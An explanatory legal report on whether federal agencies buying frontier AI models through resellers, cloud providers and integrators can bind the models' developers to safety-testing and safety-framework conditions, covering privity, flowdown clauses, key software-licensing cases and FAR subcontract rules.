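# Binding AI model developers to federal safety conditions when agencies buy through cloud providers, resellers and integrators

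## How do agencies obtain frontier models, and who has a contract with whom?

US federal agencies buy artificial intelligence much as they buy other software, through contracts that mostly fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchasing. Many of these purchases now involve frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The company that trains a model, called its developer, decides which tests to run before release and how to respond to alarming results. An agency can write requirements for those decisions into its contract, but that contract is often with a company other than the developer.

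The prime contractor is whoever signs the contract with the government. A subcontractor supplies the prime contractor, or another subcontractor, with something the contract needs. The exact definition of a subcontractor varies from clause to clause, and the differences matter for AI models. A reseller holds a government contract and sells other companies' products under it, and may do no engineering.

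Privity is the direct contractual relationship that a party normally needs to enforce a contract against another. If an agency has a contract with a reseller, and the reseller has one with a software company, the agency ordinarily cannot sue the software company for breaking a promise it made to the reseller. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) criticizes the government's habit of regulating AI through negotiated deals, partly because a deal, unlike a statute, binds only the parties that signed it.

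The usual solution is a flowdown clause, which the prime contractor must repeat in its agreements with the companies below it. This creates a series of separate contracts with similar wording, each binding only the two parties that signed it. If the prime contractor leaves out the clause, it breaches its contract with the government, but the company below it is not bound by the clause.

A safety condition is a contract requirement about how a model is tested or how its developer manages severe risks. Most AI-specific terms that agencies use today deal with other matters. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to put terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality into every new solicitation or order for a language model. A clause from the General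 Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has been in effect since October 2026 and mainly concerns government data.

### Four routes to a model

When a federal agency uses a frontier model, the party that signed the contract with it may not be the one whose computers run the model. This happens more often than one might expect.

In a direct contract, the agency and the developer sign the same document. In early May 2026, the Defense Department announced direct agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). Some of the eight, such as Oracle and Amazon Web Services (AWS), are better known for running other companies' models than for training their own. The department had signed a two-year prototype agreement with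 Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. That agreement was an "other transaction", a type of agreement outside the FAR that, as Tillipman explains, contains only the protections the two sides negotiate.

On the civilian side, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave notice in October 2026 that it intended to buy Claude from Anthropic without a competition. An HHS spokesperson said the purchase was a six-month bridge, needed because a discounted offer was about to expire. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* adds that the legal authority HHS cited would put the value below $350,000. The notice was only a statement of intent, and the bridge may have become unnecessary when Anthropic and GSA announced a new discount a few days before the old one expired.

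An agency can get commitments directly from a developer even when another company runs the model on its servers. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to sell its models to defence and civilian agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. According to LexisNexis' *OpenAI to sell AI to U.S. agencies through Amazon cloud unit*, a repost of a Reuters report, the arrangement allows OpenAI to support the Pentagon under the agreement it had reached the month before.

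The cloud route lacks that promise. The agency has an account with a cloud provider and sends its requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider bills the agency and has its own agreement with the developer, to which the agency is not a party. One example is Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that in June 2026 OpenAI's models on Bedrock were approved for federal work in GovCloud, the AWS regions for government customers. The approval was at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, and at two of the Defense Department's own security levels. Agencies can also get Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through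 its Azure cloud in much the same way.

(It is easy to read more into such approvals than they contain. FedRAMP concerns the security of a cloud service. It is no test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.)

Bedrock offers several developers' models through a single interface. AWS advertises that customers can move to Bedrock by changing one web address in their software and can adopt new models without rebuilding anything. An agency can therefore start relying on a developer's model without having dealt with that developer.

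An integrator puts the model a further step away from the agency by building it into a finished product or workflow. The best-known federal case is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System brought Claude onto classified military networks. The Pentagon's contract for Maven is with Palantir, and according to Tillipman, the rights and restrictions may be in a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer. A cloud provider was also involved, since Anthropic built its version of Claude for national-security customers on AWS infrastructure, according to Constellation Research's *Frontier AI companies land Department of Defense deals*.

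In the Palantir case, the Pentagon was also a direct customer of Anthropic at the time, so it had privity with the developer. A direct agreement covers what the developer supplies under it, but Tillipman warns that it may not fully determine how the model is used when operations run through an integrator. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that this use was through the Palantir contract.

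Claude may no longer be inside Maven. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. But the pattern of contracts does not depend on which model the product uses. Elsa, a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration, ran on Claude until the agency began moving it to Gemini after a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. A judge has since blocked the ban. Elsa kept its name through the change, but now relies on a different developer's testing.

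Agencies can also buy through a reseller's schedule contract, which is the remaining route. MeriTalk describes GSA's Multiple Award Schedule as a long-term, government-wide contract through which agencies buy commercial products from pre-approved vendors. One of those vendors is Carahsoft, a large reseller of software to government. When Anthropic offered Claude to the government for $1 in 2025, agencies could get the deal only on Carahsoft's schedule contract. Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* shows that the company also sells OpenAI's product to agencies. GSA signs the schedule contract with Carahsoft, the agency places its order with Carahsoft under that contract, and any distribution agreement is between Carahsoft and the developer. The model still runs on the developer's own service or on the cloud that the developer uses.

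Many of the early offers under OneGov, the GSA programme that negotiates government-wide prices with software makers, go through resellers, according to *OneGov IT*, GSA's guidance page for buyers and vendors. The page calls this a transition to direct contracts with the makers. On 25 November 2026, the entries for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GSA's purchasing page, *Buy SI* ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI), still told buyers to "Contact reseller". News coverage tends to hide the resellers' role, and the press releases refer to agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggest direct contracts.

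Under the OneGov deal for ChatGPT that GSA expected to take effect in October 2026, agencies can order directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic's newer deal offers the same options, though the cloud option was not yet available when the company announced the deal. Where an agency places its order may therefore determine whether it has a contract with the developer, even when the model and discount are the same. It seems unlikely that many purchasing officers consider safety testing when choosing how to order.

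Some companies also fill several of these roles at once. Google, for example, develops Gemini, runs the cloud that serves it, and holds one of the May 2026 Defense agreements. An agency that buys Gemini from Google Cloud therefore has a contract with the developer, if the Google company that signs is also the one that trains the model. If the agency uses the same account to call Claude, Google is only the host, and the agency may have no contract with Claude's developer, Anthropic.

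The government itself can be an intermediary. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which agencies try out models from several companies, and an agency using it deals with GSA. By the spring of 2026, 15 pilot agencies were on the platform, and GSA now charges a platform fee and passes on the usage costs. An agency's prime contractor can also be an intermediary, though a less visible one. According to GSA's OneGov guidance, Part 51 of the FAR lets an agency authorise its prime contractor to order from OneGov agreements when that supports the contractor's work. The contractor then places the order, which adds another party between the agency and the developer.

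### How much federal use is indirect?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often agencies buy through intermediaries, and the government's inventory of AI uses can't supply one. The 2025 edition has about 3,600 entries, according to FedScoop, but it leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, where the Palantir case belongs. For the uses it does cover, it lists the vendor but not how the agency bought the product. Government Executive (2026) counted 102 uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, and those entries would look the same whether the agency had bought Copilot from Microsoft or from a reseller.

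Agencies often leave out even the vendor's name. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register on a little-known site, found that agencies had filled in the vendor field for 115 of the 445 uses they rated high-impact, about a quarter, and some of those entries are placeholders such as "Not available". AI Analytics declines to infer any contract from the field, which seems right.

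Other figures also don't measure federal use of frontier models by purchasing route. Anthropic's figure of roughly 500 government organisations using Claude combines federal, state and local bodies and is not split by route. The newsletter divergentcompute added up Palantir's federal contract obligations from public spending data and got $1.02 billion for fiscal year 2025, up from $541 million the year before. Those totals cover one integrator's whole federal business, including work unrelated to frontier models.

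GSA's purchasing page directs buyers of all four leading developers' products to a reseller. This may be the best available hint of how much agencies buy indirectly, and it is evidence that buying through resellers is common for civilian agencies. It doesn't show what share of use comes through resellers, and a single large direct contract could account for more use than many small orders.

### One purchase, four agreements

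Suppose that Agency A has a backlog of documents and buys a document-review product from Reseller R. Integrator I built the product. Each time an official uploads a file, the product sends the text to a frontier model that Cloud Provider C hosts, and C licenses that model from Developer D. Behind the purchase are four agreements:

1. A and R have the government contract, most likely an order under R's schedule contract with GSA. R is the prime contractor.
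2. R and I have a resale agreement, which lets R sell I's product.
3. I and C have a cloud-service agreement, under which I pays for its use of the model.
4. C and D have a licence, which lets C host the model and sell access to it.

A is a party to the top agreement and D to the bottom one, so they have no contract with each other. Real chains can include other links. For example, C may require its customers to accept D's terms before they can turn on the model, which would give D and I some direct relationship but still leave A without one to D. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a guide for contractors, describes a similar arrangement as common, with one vendor developing the model, another hosting it and a third building it into an application. The example here adds a reseller.

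Suppose A writes two safety conditions into its order. The first is that the model was tested for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether it could give real help to someone making a biological weapon or could break into computer networks without much human guidance. The second is that the model's developer follows a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

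R can sign this, but the two conditions commit it to different things. Testing before release is a past event that concerns one version of the model. If D has published its results, R can read them and vouch for them, though it can't check them. Keeping to a framework is conduct that continues after A has signed, and D alone decides whether to run the tests again on the next version or delay a release when a result is bad. R can promise A that D will do these things, and can owe A something if D does not, but R, I and C can't do them in D's place.

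A flowdown clause works well for a condition about data, because every company that receives the clause can act on it. For example, if A requires that nobody train a model on its documents, I and C can each comply by their own conduct, since the documents pass through their systems. With A's safety conditions, three companies would pass along a requirement that none of them can carry out, in the hope that it reaches the company that can.

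For the condition to reach D, R would have to obtain the promise from I, I from C, and C from D. The last step looks the hardest. C and D probably agreed their licence before A considered buying anything, and A's document-review order is a very small part of the business that licence covers. OMB recognised a version of this difficulty in its memorandum. When an agency buys from a third party, product information and the possibility of changing the product "will depend on the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate" (quoted in Federal News Network, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*, 2025). OMB was writing about truthfulness and neutrality, where an agency mostly needs documents from the developer, whereas A's framework condition would require D to hold back a model it wanted to sell.

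## What can the government enforce against a company it has no contract with?

Under contract law, the government can usually enforce very little against a company it has no contract with. If Developer D abandons its safety framework, Agency A can act against Reseller R, which signed the order, and must then hope that R has a claim against the next company. Courts recognise a few exceptions, as two cases about software that agencies bought through resellers show. In both, the software maker sued the government, so they are suggestive at best about the reverse situation, where an agency tries to hold a maker to a promise.

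### The privity rule in both directions

The Contract Disputes Act governs most disputes over federal purchases. It lets a contractor submit a claim to the agency's contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, and appeal the officer's decision to a board. The Act defines a contractor as a party to a federal contract other than the government. A subcontractor isn't a party to a federal contract, so it normally can't use this procedure.

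Going to court instead doesn't solve the problem. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. In *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (2024), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract disputes, restated the old rule that the government consents to contract suits only from those in privity with it, meaning those with a direct contract. The rule also spares an agency from arguing with dozens of suppliers it never chose, some of which the prime contractor may already have paid.

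Sovereign immunity isn't an obstacle when the government sues. The agency's difficulty is that the developer never promised it anything. Its contracting officer can't use the Contract Disputes Act's procedure against the developer either, because the Act covers government claims only against contractors, and the developer isn't one. The agency would have to sue in an ordinary federal court and find a legal theory that gives it rights against the developer.

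Agencies rarely want to do this, because R is responsible to A for the whole order, including the parts that other companies supply, and A can withhold R's payment. Having a single company to hold responsible is much of the reason the government uses a prime contractor.

### Avue: does incorporating the maker's terms make it a party?

Avue Technologies makes software that automates administrative work, and it sold agencies subscriptions through Carahsoft. In 2012 Carahsoft and GSA added Avue's product and licence terms to Carahsoft's schedule contract. The attached copy of the terms was an unsigned, undated template with a placeholder for the client's name. It included a line saying that nobody needed to sign if the terms became part of a government contract.

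The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered a subscription in September 2015. A year later, Avue learned from an anonymous text message that the FDA did not intend to renew it. Avue investigated how FDA staff had used their accounts and accused the agency of violating the licence terms and Avue's intellectual property rights. The FDA's contracting officer replied that its contract was with Carahsoft, and that Avue could ask Carahsoft to bring a claim on its behalf. Carahsoft did not bring one, and Avue went by itself to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes with civilian agencies.

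The Board dismissed the case without deciding whether Avue and the government had a contract. It reasoned that even if they did, the licence alone was not a procurement contract, because the government had acquired nothing directly from Avue.

The Federal Circuit vacated that decision in March 2024. The court said the Board should have considered the licence together with the schedule contract or the FDA's order. The government conceded that this larger contract was a procurement contract, but its lawyer insisted at oral argument that the contract was with Carahsoft. To get its case heard, Avue only had to make a non-frivolous allegation that it was a party to the larger contract, though it would have to prove this later.

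The opinion establishes what a software maker has to allege, but leaves open whether incorporating a maker's terms ever gives the maker a contract with the government. Both sides had invited the court to decide this privity question, but it sent the question back to the Board instead.

If Avue's theory were right, an agency could try it in reverse, arguing that a developer whose terms are part of the order is a party to the order and owes the agency whatever those terms promise. But while two parties can agree to give an outsider a right, they can't impose a duty on an outsider that hasn't consented to it. Avue didn't face this difficulty because it had written its terms for exactly this use and wanted them enforced, but D may not know that A's order exists.

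A software licence mostly lists what the customer may and may not do. If D's terms contain no promise about safety testing, incorporating them gives A no such promise to enforce, whichever document prevails in a conflict.

### Claims through the prime contractor

The FDA suggested to Avue the standard way around the privity rule, a sponsored or "pass-through" claim, in which the prime contractor brings the supplier's claim against the government in its own name. Under a rule named after *Severin v. United States* (1943), the prime contractor must be liable to the supplier for the loss. It must also be willing to bring the claim, and a reseller may not want to fight one of its best customers over another company's software. *Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor Who Delivered Software Through GSA Reseller Cannot Pursue Claim Directly Against the Government*, a law-firm newsletter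 on the Board's earlier ruling, advises software vendors to consider whether their reseller agreements permit or require such claims. A guide on LexBlog adds that software makers should get their licence terms into the reseller's government contract and avoid side agreements.

An agency has no exact equivalent. It can claim against R and leave R to claim against Integrator I. It could also have R assign it R's rights under the resale agreement, and enforce them directly. But R can assign only the rights it has, and in the example it has rights against I and none against D.

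### Third-party beneficiaries

A person or company outside a contract can enforce it if the parties intended it to benefit that outsider directly. Merely standing to gain from the contract isn't enough. The usual example in federal contracting is a subcontractor worried about getting paid. If the government agrees to make its payments jointly to the prime contractor and the subcontractor, but then pays the prime contractor alone, the subcontractor may be able to sue.

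This looks like the most promising exception for an agency because it avoids the problem of consent. If D promises Cloud Provider C to follow its safety framework, D has accepted the duty, and the only question is who else may enforce it. If the licence expressly gave that right to C's federal customers, A would have a good argument.

Without such a sentence, the argument is weak. C has its own reasons to want a safe model, so a general promise from D to C would not show that they had A in mind. Commercial agreements also often exclude third-party rights. A may never see the licence, which makes it hard to find out whether there is anything to enforce.

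### Bitmanagement: a contract by email

An implied-in-fact contract is a real agreement that the parties never put into a formal document but that a court infers from their conduct. The usual test requires that both sides intended to contract, that there was an unambiguous offer and acceptance, and that each side gave something in return (consideration). When the United States is a party, the official who made the agreement must also have had actual authority to bind the government.

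The US Navy ended up with such an agreement by accident. It bought a graphics program from Bitmanagement, a German company, through a reseller called Planet 9, so that its engineers could view naval bases in three dimensions. The Navy bought one copy in 2006, 100 in 2008 and 18 in 2012, for about $36,000 in total. Planet 9's agreement with Bitmanagement barred it from making any binding statement on the company's behalf. Bitmanagement and the government later stipulated that there was no privity of contract between them.

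Meanwhile, the Navy and Bitmanagement were emailing each other. Licences tied to particular computers didn't suit the Navy's network, so in 2011 they discussed a "floating" licence, which would let the Navy install the program widely as long as tracking software called Flexera limited how many people used it at once. A Navy manager set out the plan, and Bitmanagement's financial officer replied, "That is our understanding as well." They exchanged drafts of a direct agreement but never signed one. The Navy began installing the program across its network in 2013, eventually on more than 429,000 computers, and Flexera failed to limit its use.

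Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement in the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for many money claims against the government. That court found that the company had authorised the copying. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit left that finding in place but had "grave doubts" about it, since it was far from clear that two parties who had misunderstood the technology could have had a meeting of minds about it. A concurring judge saw no licence at all. The Navy still lost, because tracking was a condition of the implied licence and the Navy had not met it, so its copies infringed.

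The case is relevant to A's position because the court found an implied agreement between two parties that had deliberately dealt through an intermediary. An express contract ordinarily rules out an implied one on the same subject. The Federal Circuit declined to apply that rule, in part because the Navy's written contracts were with Planet 9, which had no authority to act for Bitmanagement, and none of them covered mass copying.

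Suppose D's staff tell A's officials by email that every new version will go through dangerous-capability tests before release, and the officials answer that they are buying on that basis. A could argue that D is bound, but its argument would be weaker than the Navy's. Bitmanagement had given permission to copy, and the court noted that such an implied permission can exist even if the other side gives nothing in return. A promise to keep running tests normally needs consideration to be binding, and A pays R rather than D. The officials writing the emails may also lack authority to make contracts. If A can rely only on the framework on D's website, its argument is weaker still, because a public policy that D can revise at will doesn't look much like an offer to a particular agency.

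### When the reseller can speak for the maker

Planet 9 had no power to bind Bitmanagement. A contract that a reseller signs as the maker's agent binds the maker if the maker gave the reseller authority to sign it, or led the buyer to believe that it had.

Courts more often hear this argument from suppliers, who claim that the prime contractor was buying as the government's agent and that they therefore have a contract with the government. Courts are reluctant to agree, and look for clear consent to the agency relationship in the contract and for the government's acceptance of direct liability for the price.

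A more recent dispute shows how much a reseller's authority can matter. As the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026) recounts, the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to exchange health records more easily, and their contractor chose a program made by 4DD Holdings. The government got its licences through an authorised reseller, Immix, and the contractor went on to make thousands of unauthorised copies. The government argued that it had an implied licence, as the Navy had. The Court of Federal Claims disagreed. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court distinguished *Bitmanagement* partly on the ground that Immix could bind 4DD, and that its contract with the government incorporated 4DD's licence. An express agreement already covered the copying, which left no room for an implied one. (4DD won $12.7 million and appealed.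 The Federal Circuit vacated the award in July 2026, and Mealey's' *Software Makers* (2026) reports that the software companies have asked for a rehearing.)

A single line in a distribution agreement, which the agency may never have read, can decide whether the agency has rights against the developer. When a reseller such as Carahsoft sells a developer's own product, it is at least plausible that the reseller has some authority to bind the developer. This is not plausible in A's case, because R deals with I, which deals with C, and none of them needs D's authority to sign its own contract.

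The two copyright cases are also in tension on a point that affects drafting. If A puts a detailed safety condition into its order with R, D can argue that an express contract already covers the subject, so the emails add nothing. The Federal Circuit would look at all the circumstances before accepting that argument from D, which was not a party to the order. A is still better off with the written condition, because it at least gives A a claim against R.

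### D breaks its framework

Suppose D's framework commits it to testing every new version for the ability to break into computer networks, and to withholding any version that is too capable. D releases a version without running the tests. C starts serving it, and I's document-review product works as well as before. A learns of the lapse from the news.

If a model's developer doesn't follow its framework, what the agency can do to the reseller depends on what the reseller promised. If the reseller promised that the developer would follow the framework, the reseller has broken its contract, even though it did nothing wrong itself. If it promised only to repeat the condition in its agreement with the next company in the supply chain, and did so, it has kept its promise, and the agency has no claim against it for what the developer did.

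If R made the stronger promise, the government's usual terms for commercial purchases let A refuse to accept or pay for a service that doesn't meet the order. A can also demand that R fix the problem by a deadline, and terminate the order for cause if R doesn't. A can terminate for its own convenience without a breach, but then it has to pay for the work done so far and for some of R's costs.

R may argue that it could not control D's conduct. Federal contracts excuse some failures on that ground, but under the standard default clause for fixed-price supply contracts, a subcontractor's failure excuses the prime contractor only if the cause was beyond the control of both. D could have run its own tests, so the cause was within its control. Applying this rule assumes that D is a subcontractor, which is open to dispute.

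The reseller faces a demand for a fix but has no way to run the missing tests. It could ask the integrator to go back to the previous version of the model, if the cloud provider still offers it, or to switch to another developer's model, which a service like Bedrock makes fairly easy. Either change would give the agency a product that meets the order, but the original developer still wouldn't have to do the testing.

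If R's resale agreement with I contains the same promise about the developer, R can recover its losses by withholding its own payments to I, or by claiming its lost profit and whatever it owes A. But I's own claim against C would probably fail, because I most likely accepted C's standard cloud terms, and a customer of its size has little chance of adding a promise about D's safety framework to them.

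Suppose A's order was worth $300,000 a year and C charged I $10,000 a year for the use of the model. When A terminates the order, R recovers its loss from I, and I has no claim against C. I therefore bears most of the cost of D's decision, though it had no say in it. If the resale agreement had lacked the promise too, R would have borne the cost instead.

The gap also protects the companies above it. C owes I nothing, so it has almost no loss to pass on and would have little to claim from D, even if their licence contained a perfect safety promise. Adding the missing term to the cloud agreement would help only somewhat, because cloud providers commonly cap what they owe a customer at roughly what the customer has recently paid. On the figures above, C might be liable for about $10,000. If D skipped the tests, it would probably lose its share of the usage fees from one document-review product.

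### Why damages fit this kind of breach badly

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If D had run the tests and the version had passed, A would have had the same product reviewing the same documents. So a court could find that R broke the contract but award A only a token sum.

An agency might argue that an untested model is worth less than a tested one and ask for the difference, but nobody publishes separate prices for the two. The Navy's case suggests how a court might set a value. After the 2021 ruling, Bitmanagement asked for $85.9 million, or $200 for each of the 429,567 copies. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, based on the licence the two sides would hypothetically have negotiated and mainly on how much the Navy had used the program. The Federal Circuit affirmed that amount in *Bitmanagement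 Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), explaining that the law compensates the copyright owner's loss, not the value the government obtained.

This was a copyright award under a statute for claims against the government, so it doesn't bind a court in an ordinary contract case. But ordinary contract damages also start from the claimant's loss, so A could not normally claim the money D saved by skipping the tests or earned by releasing early, even though that money might tempt D to do so.

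The comparison changes if the tests would have shown that the model was dangerous, but A may still have lost nothing. If criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and none of them is a party to any of the four agreements. A's damages would not include their losses, however large, even though safety frameworks exist largely to protect people in that position.

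The agency and the reseller could agree in advance on the damages owed for a breach. Courts enforce such clauses when the sum is a reasonable forecast of the loss, and refuse when it is a penalty. The agency would struggle to justify a large forecast for a breach that usually costs it nothing. A court order to carry out the promise would suit the problem better, but the reseller can't obey an order to run the developer's tests.

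*Bitmanagement* suggests a better way to draft the term. A party that breaks a promise ordinarily owes damages, while a party that fails to meet a condition loses whatever depended on it, which for the Navy was permission to copy. Courts presume that a term is a promise unless the parties clearly meant it as a condition, so A could state plainly in its order that it will pay for the use of a model version only if the developer has published dangerous-capability results for that version. A would not have to prove any loss, and R would have a reason to insist that I use a tested version. The condition works well for testing because R can look for a published report. It works less well for adherence to a framework because neither A nor R can easily see whether D is following one. In both cases, D remains free to give up the sale rather than comply.

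The government can sue D for fraud without having a contract with it. Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim for payment to the government. If D invented test results and R relied on them to bill A, the government could sue D directly for three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. It would have to show that D made a false statement and that the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay. A developer that published its framework intending to follow it, and later stopped, has probably not committed fraud unless it kept claiming to follow it.

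## Do federal flowdown rules treat a model developer as a subcontractor?

A flowdown clause usually applies to a model's developer only if the developer's own agreement counts as a subcontract. Under the general federal definitions, an agreement to license the model to a cloud provider on standing commercial terms probably doesn't count, but an agreement to build a special version for one government contract almost certainly does. The answer is much less clear when the developer runs the model itself and an integrator's product sends requests to it.

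Even if federal rules clearly treated a model developer as a subcontractor, that would give an agency only limited help. The rules bar agencies from imposing most clauses on companies that supply commercial products, and none of the clauses they allow covers testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

### Subcontracts and subcontractors

Part 44 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines "subcontractor" and "subcontract" separately. A subcontractor is any business, including a distributor, that provides goods or services "to or for" the prime contractor or another subcontractor. A subcontract is a subcontractor's contract to furnish supplies or services "for performance of a prime contract or a subcontract".

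Read literally, the definition of "subcontractor" would include the company that sells Reseller R its office electricity. The definition of "subcontract" is narrower and covers only supplies or services for the government work. According to an article in the National Law Review, the test is purpose, and an agreement to support the prime contractor's performance is a subcontract whatever the parties call it.

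Neither definition requires the supplier to know about the government contract or limits how many companies may be between the supplier and the agency. But to be a subcontractor, a company must supply the prime contractor or another subcontractor. In the document-review example, Integrator I gets the model from Cloud Provider C, which gets it from Developer D, so whether D is a subcontractor depends partly on whether C is one.

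The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began replacing the whole text in 2025. It first issued each new part as a model class deviation, an approved departure from the rules that agencies can use before formal rulemaking. It has since started proposing formal rules. The FAR Council's new *Part 44* (2026) keeps both definitions unchanged.

Clause 52.244-6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), has its own definition of a subcontract, which "includes" a transfer between divisions, subsidiaries or affiliates of a contractor or subcontractor. The overhaul keeps this definition in substance. The word "includes" suggests that it adds to the general definition rather than replacing it. In a group such as Google, which both trains and hosts models, if one company holds the government contract and obtains Gemini from another,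 the transfer between them can therefore be a subcontract.

### An exclusion for suppliers with many customers

Congress has tried to keep some ordinary supply agreements out of these definitions. A 2016 defence law excluded agreements for "commodities" that a contractor intends to use in many contracts and that are "not identifiable to any particular contract". A year later, Congress added the same wording for civilian agencies in the U.S. Code's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*.

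Neither version appears in the general FAR definitions. When the Department of Defense wrote a rule to carry out the 2016 law, companies commented that "identifiable" was ambiguous and "commodities" was undefined. The department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023) postponed the definition to a separate rulemaking, to keep it consistent with a parallel change to the FAR. The 2026 overhaul text for part 44 still doesn't contain the exclusion.

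In December 2025 Congress rewrote the defence version, now in section 3452 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Relationship of Other Provisions of Law to Procurement of Commercial Products*). It made clear that the exclusion covers agreements by subcontractors as well as prime contractors. It also replaced "commodities", the word the civilian statute kept, with "products or services". A developer would have trouble calling a distinctive frontier model a commodity, but can easily call it a product or service.

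The U.S. Code's *Limitation on required flowdown of contract clauses to subcontractors* (2025) bars the Pentagon from requiring any clauses in such standing supply agreements, apart from a few exceptions that mostly concern foreign sourcing. For ordinary commercial subcontracts, the same section limits the Pentagon to clauses on a published list. That limit, unlike the bar for standing supply agreements, applies only to subcontracts signed after the department publishes the list.

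Section 3452 doesn't authorise waiving any requirement for a first-tier subcontract (one directly below the prime contractor) if the prime contractor merely resells another company's commercial product without adding value. If A were a defence agency, Section 3452's reseller rule would apply to R's agreement with I, but not to agreements further down the chain. If R instead resold D's own chatbot, the rule could apply to R's agreement with D. But D might argue that the rule doesn't apply because a standing distribution agreement isn't a "subcontract" under the same section. Congress is very unlikely to have wanted the rule to be so easy to avoid, but the wording permits D's argument.

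Both exclusions also define "subcontract" only for the subsections that contain them, which deal with lists of laws and clauses. D could therefore be a subcontractor for one purpose and not for another. For example, DFARS's *Definitions* for the Pentagon's inventory of service contracts leaves out long-term supplier agreements that benefit several contracts or that the contractor normally charges to overhead. That exclusion is close to what a developer would want, but it applies only to the inventory.

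### Why the list of commercial flowdowns is short

Companies that sell mainly to the public often don't want to change how they operate for one government customer. *Contractual Flowdowns*, a paper by the defence-industry association NDIA, recounts that Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act in 1994 to remove requirements unique to the government and encourage agencies to buy commercial products. Under the older FAR text, agencies could therefore require commercial subcontractors to accept only clauses that implemented a law or executive order or matched customary commercial practice.

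The list grew anyway, from four mandatory flowdowns for commercial subcontracts in 1995 to 27 in January 2025, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), which represents companies that sell to agencies. Both groups want fewer clauses, but readers can check their counts against the regulation.

The overhaul's list, in the version of clause 52.244-6 dated November 2025, has 21 clauses, some with alternate wording:

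| Subject | Clauses that flow down to commercial subcontracts |
|---|---|
| Ethics and whistleblowing | Code of business ethics (52.203-13); whistleblower rights (52.203-17); ban on certain internal confidentiality agreements (52.203-19) |
| Labour | Veterans (52.222-35 and 52.222-37); workers with disabilities (52.222-36); notice of labour rights (52.222-40); service-contract labour standards and two exemptions (52.222-41, 52.222-51 and 52.222-53); human trafficking (52.222-50); employment eligibility (52.222-54); paid sick leave (52.222-62) |
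| Security and identity | Identity checks on personnel (52.204-9); security prohibitions and exclusions (52.240-91); security requirements (52.240-92) |
| Privacy | Privacy training (52.224-3) |
| Small business | Use of small businesses (52.219-8); faster payment of small subcontractors (52.232-40) |
| Other | Private security work abroad (52.225-26); US-flag ships (52.247-64) |

Each clause applies only under its own conditions, so a supplier of an online service would receive fewer than 21. The clause on US-flag ships, for instance, has little relevance to a language model.

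Under the FAR Council's text, agencies also may not require a contractor to apply any unlisted clause to its suppliers of commercial products or services. I, C and D are all probably such suppliers. Under these general rules, A therefore can't require R to flow its two safety conditions down to them, even if D is plainly a subcontractor. However, an agency can depart from the FAR with an approved deviation, and GSA's language-model clause uses its own definition of a subcontractor.

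R can still choose to ask I for the promises. The older clause expressly let contractors add "a minimal number of additional clauses" that they needed to meet their own obligations. The overhaul drops this sentence, but its ban covers only what agencies require. The 2023 defence rule also barred contractors themselves, in some circumstances, from passing unneeded FAR and DFARS clauses to commercial suppliers. A safety condition that A drafted itself would be neither a FAR nor a DFARS clause.

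A also can't rely on the FAR's procedure for approving subcontracts. On some larger contracts, the contractor must get the contracting officer's consent before it signs certain subcontracts, which gives the agency some control over the contractor's suppliers. These consent rules don't apply to prime contracts for commercial products or services. Even when they apply, the officer cannot consent to a subcontract that would oblige the officer to deal directly with the subcontractor.

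### Three security clauses

Flowdown clauses differ in what they require of a supplier, and three security clauses are useful models for a safety condition. The first is the basic safeguarding clause (52.204-21), which requires a company to protect computer systems that hold non-public information about a federal contract, for example by limiting who can log in. A contractor must pass the clause to a subcontractor whose systems may store or transmit such information, and the subcontractor must then secure those systems itself.

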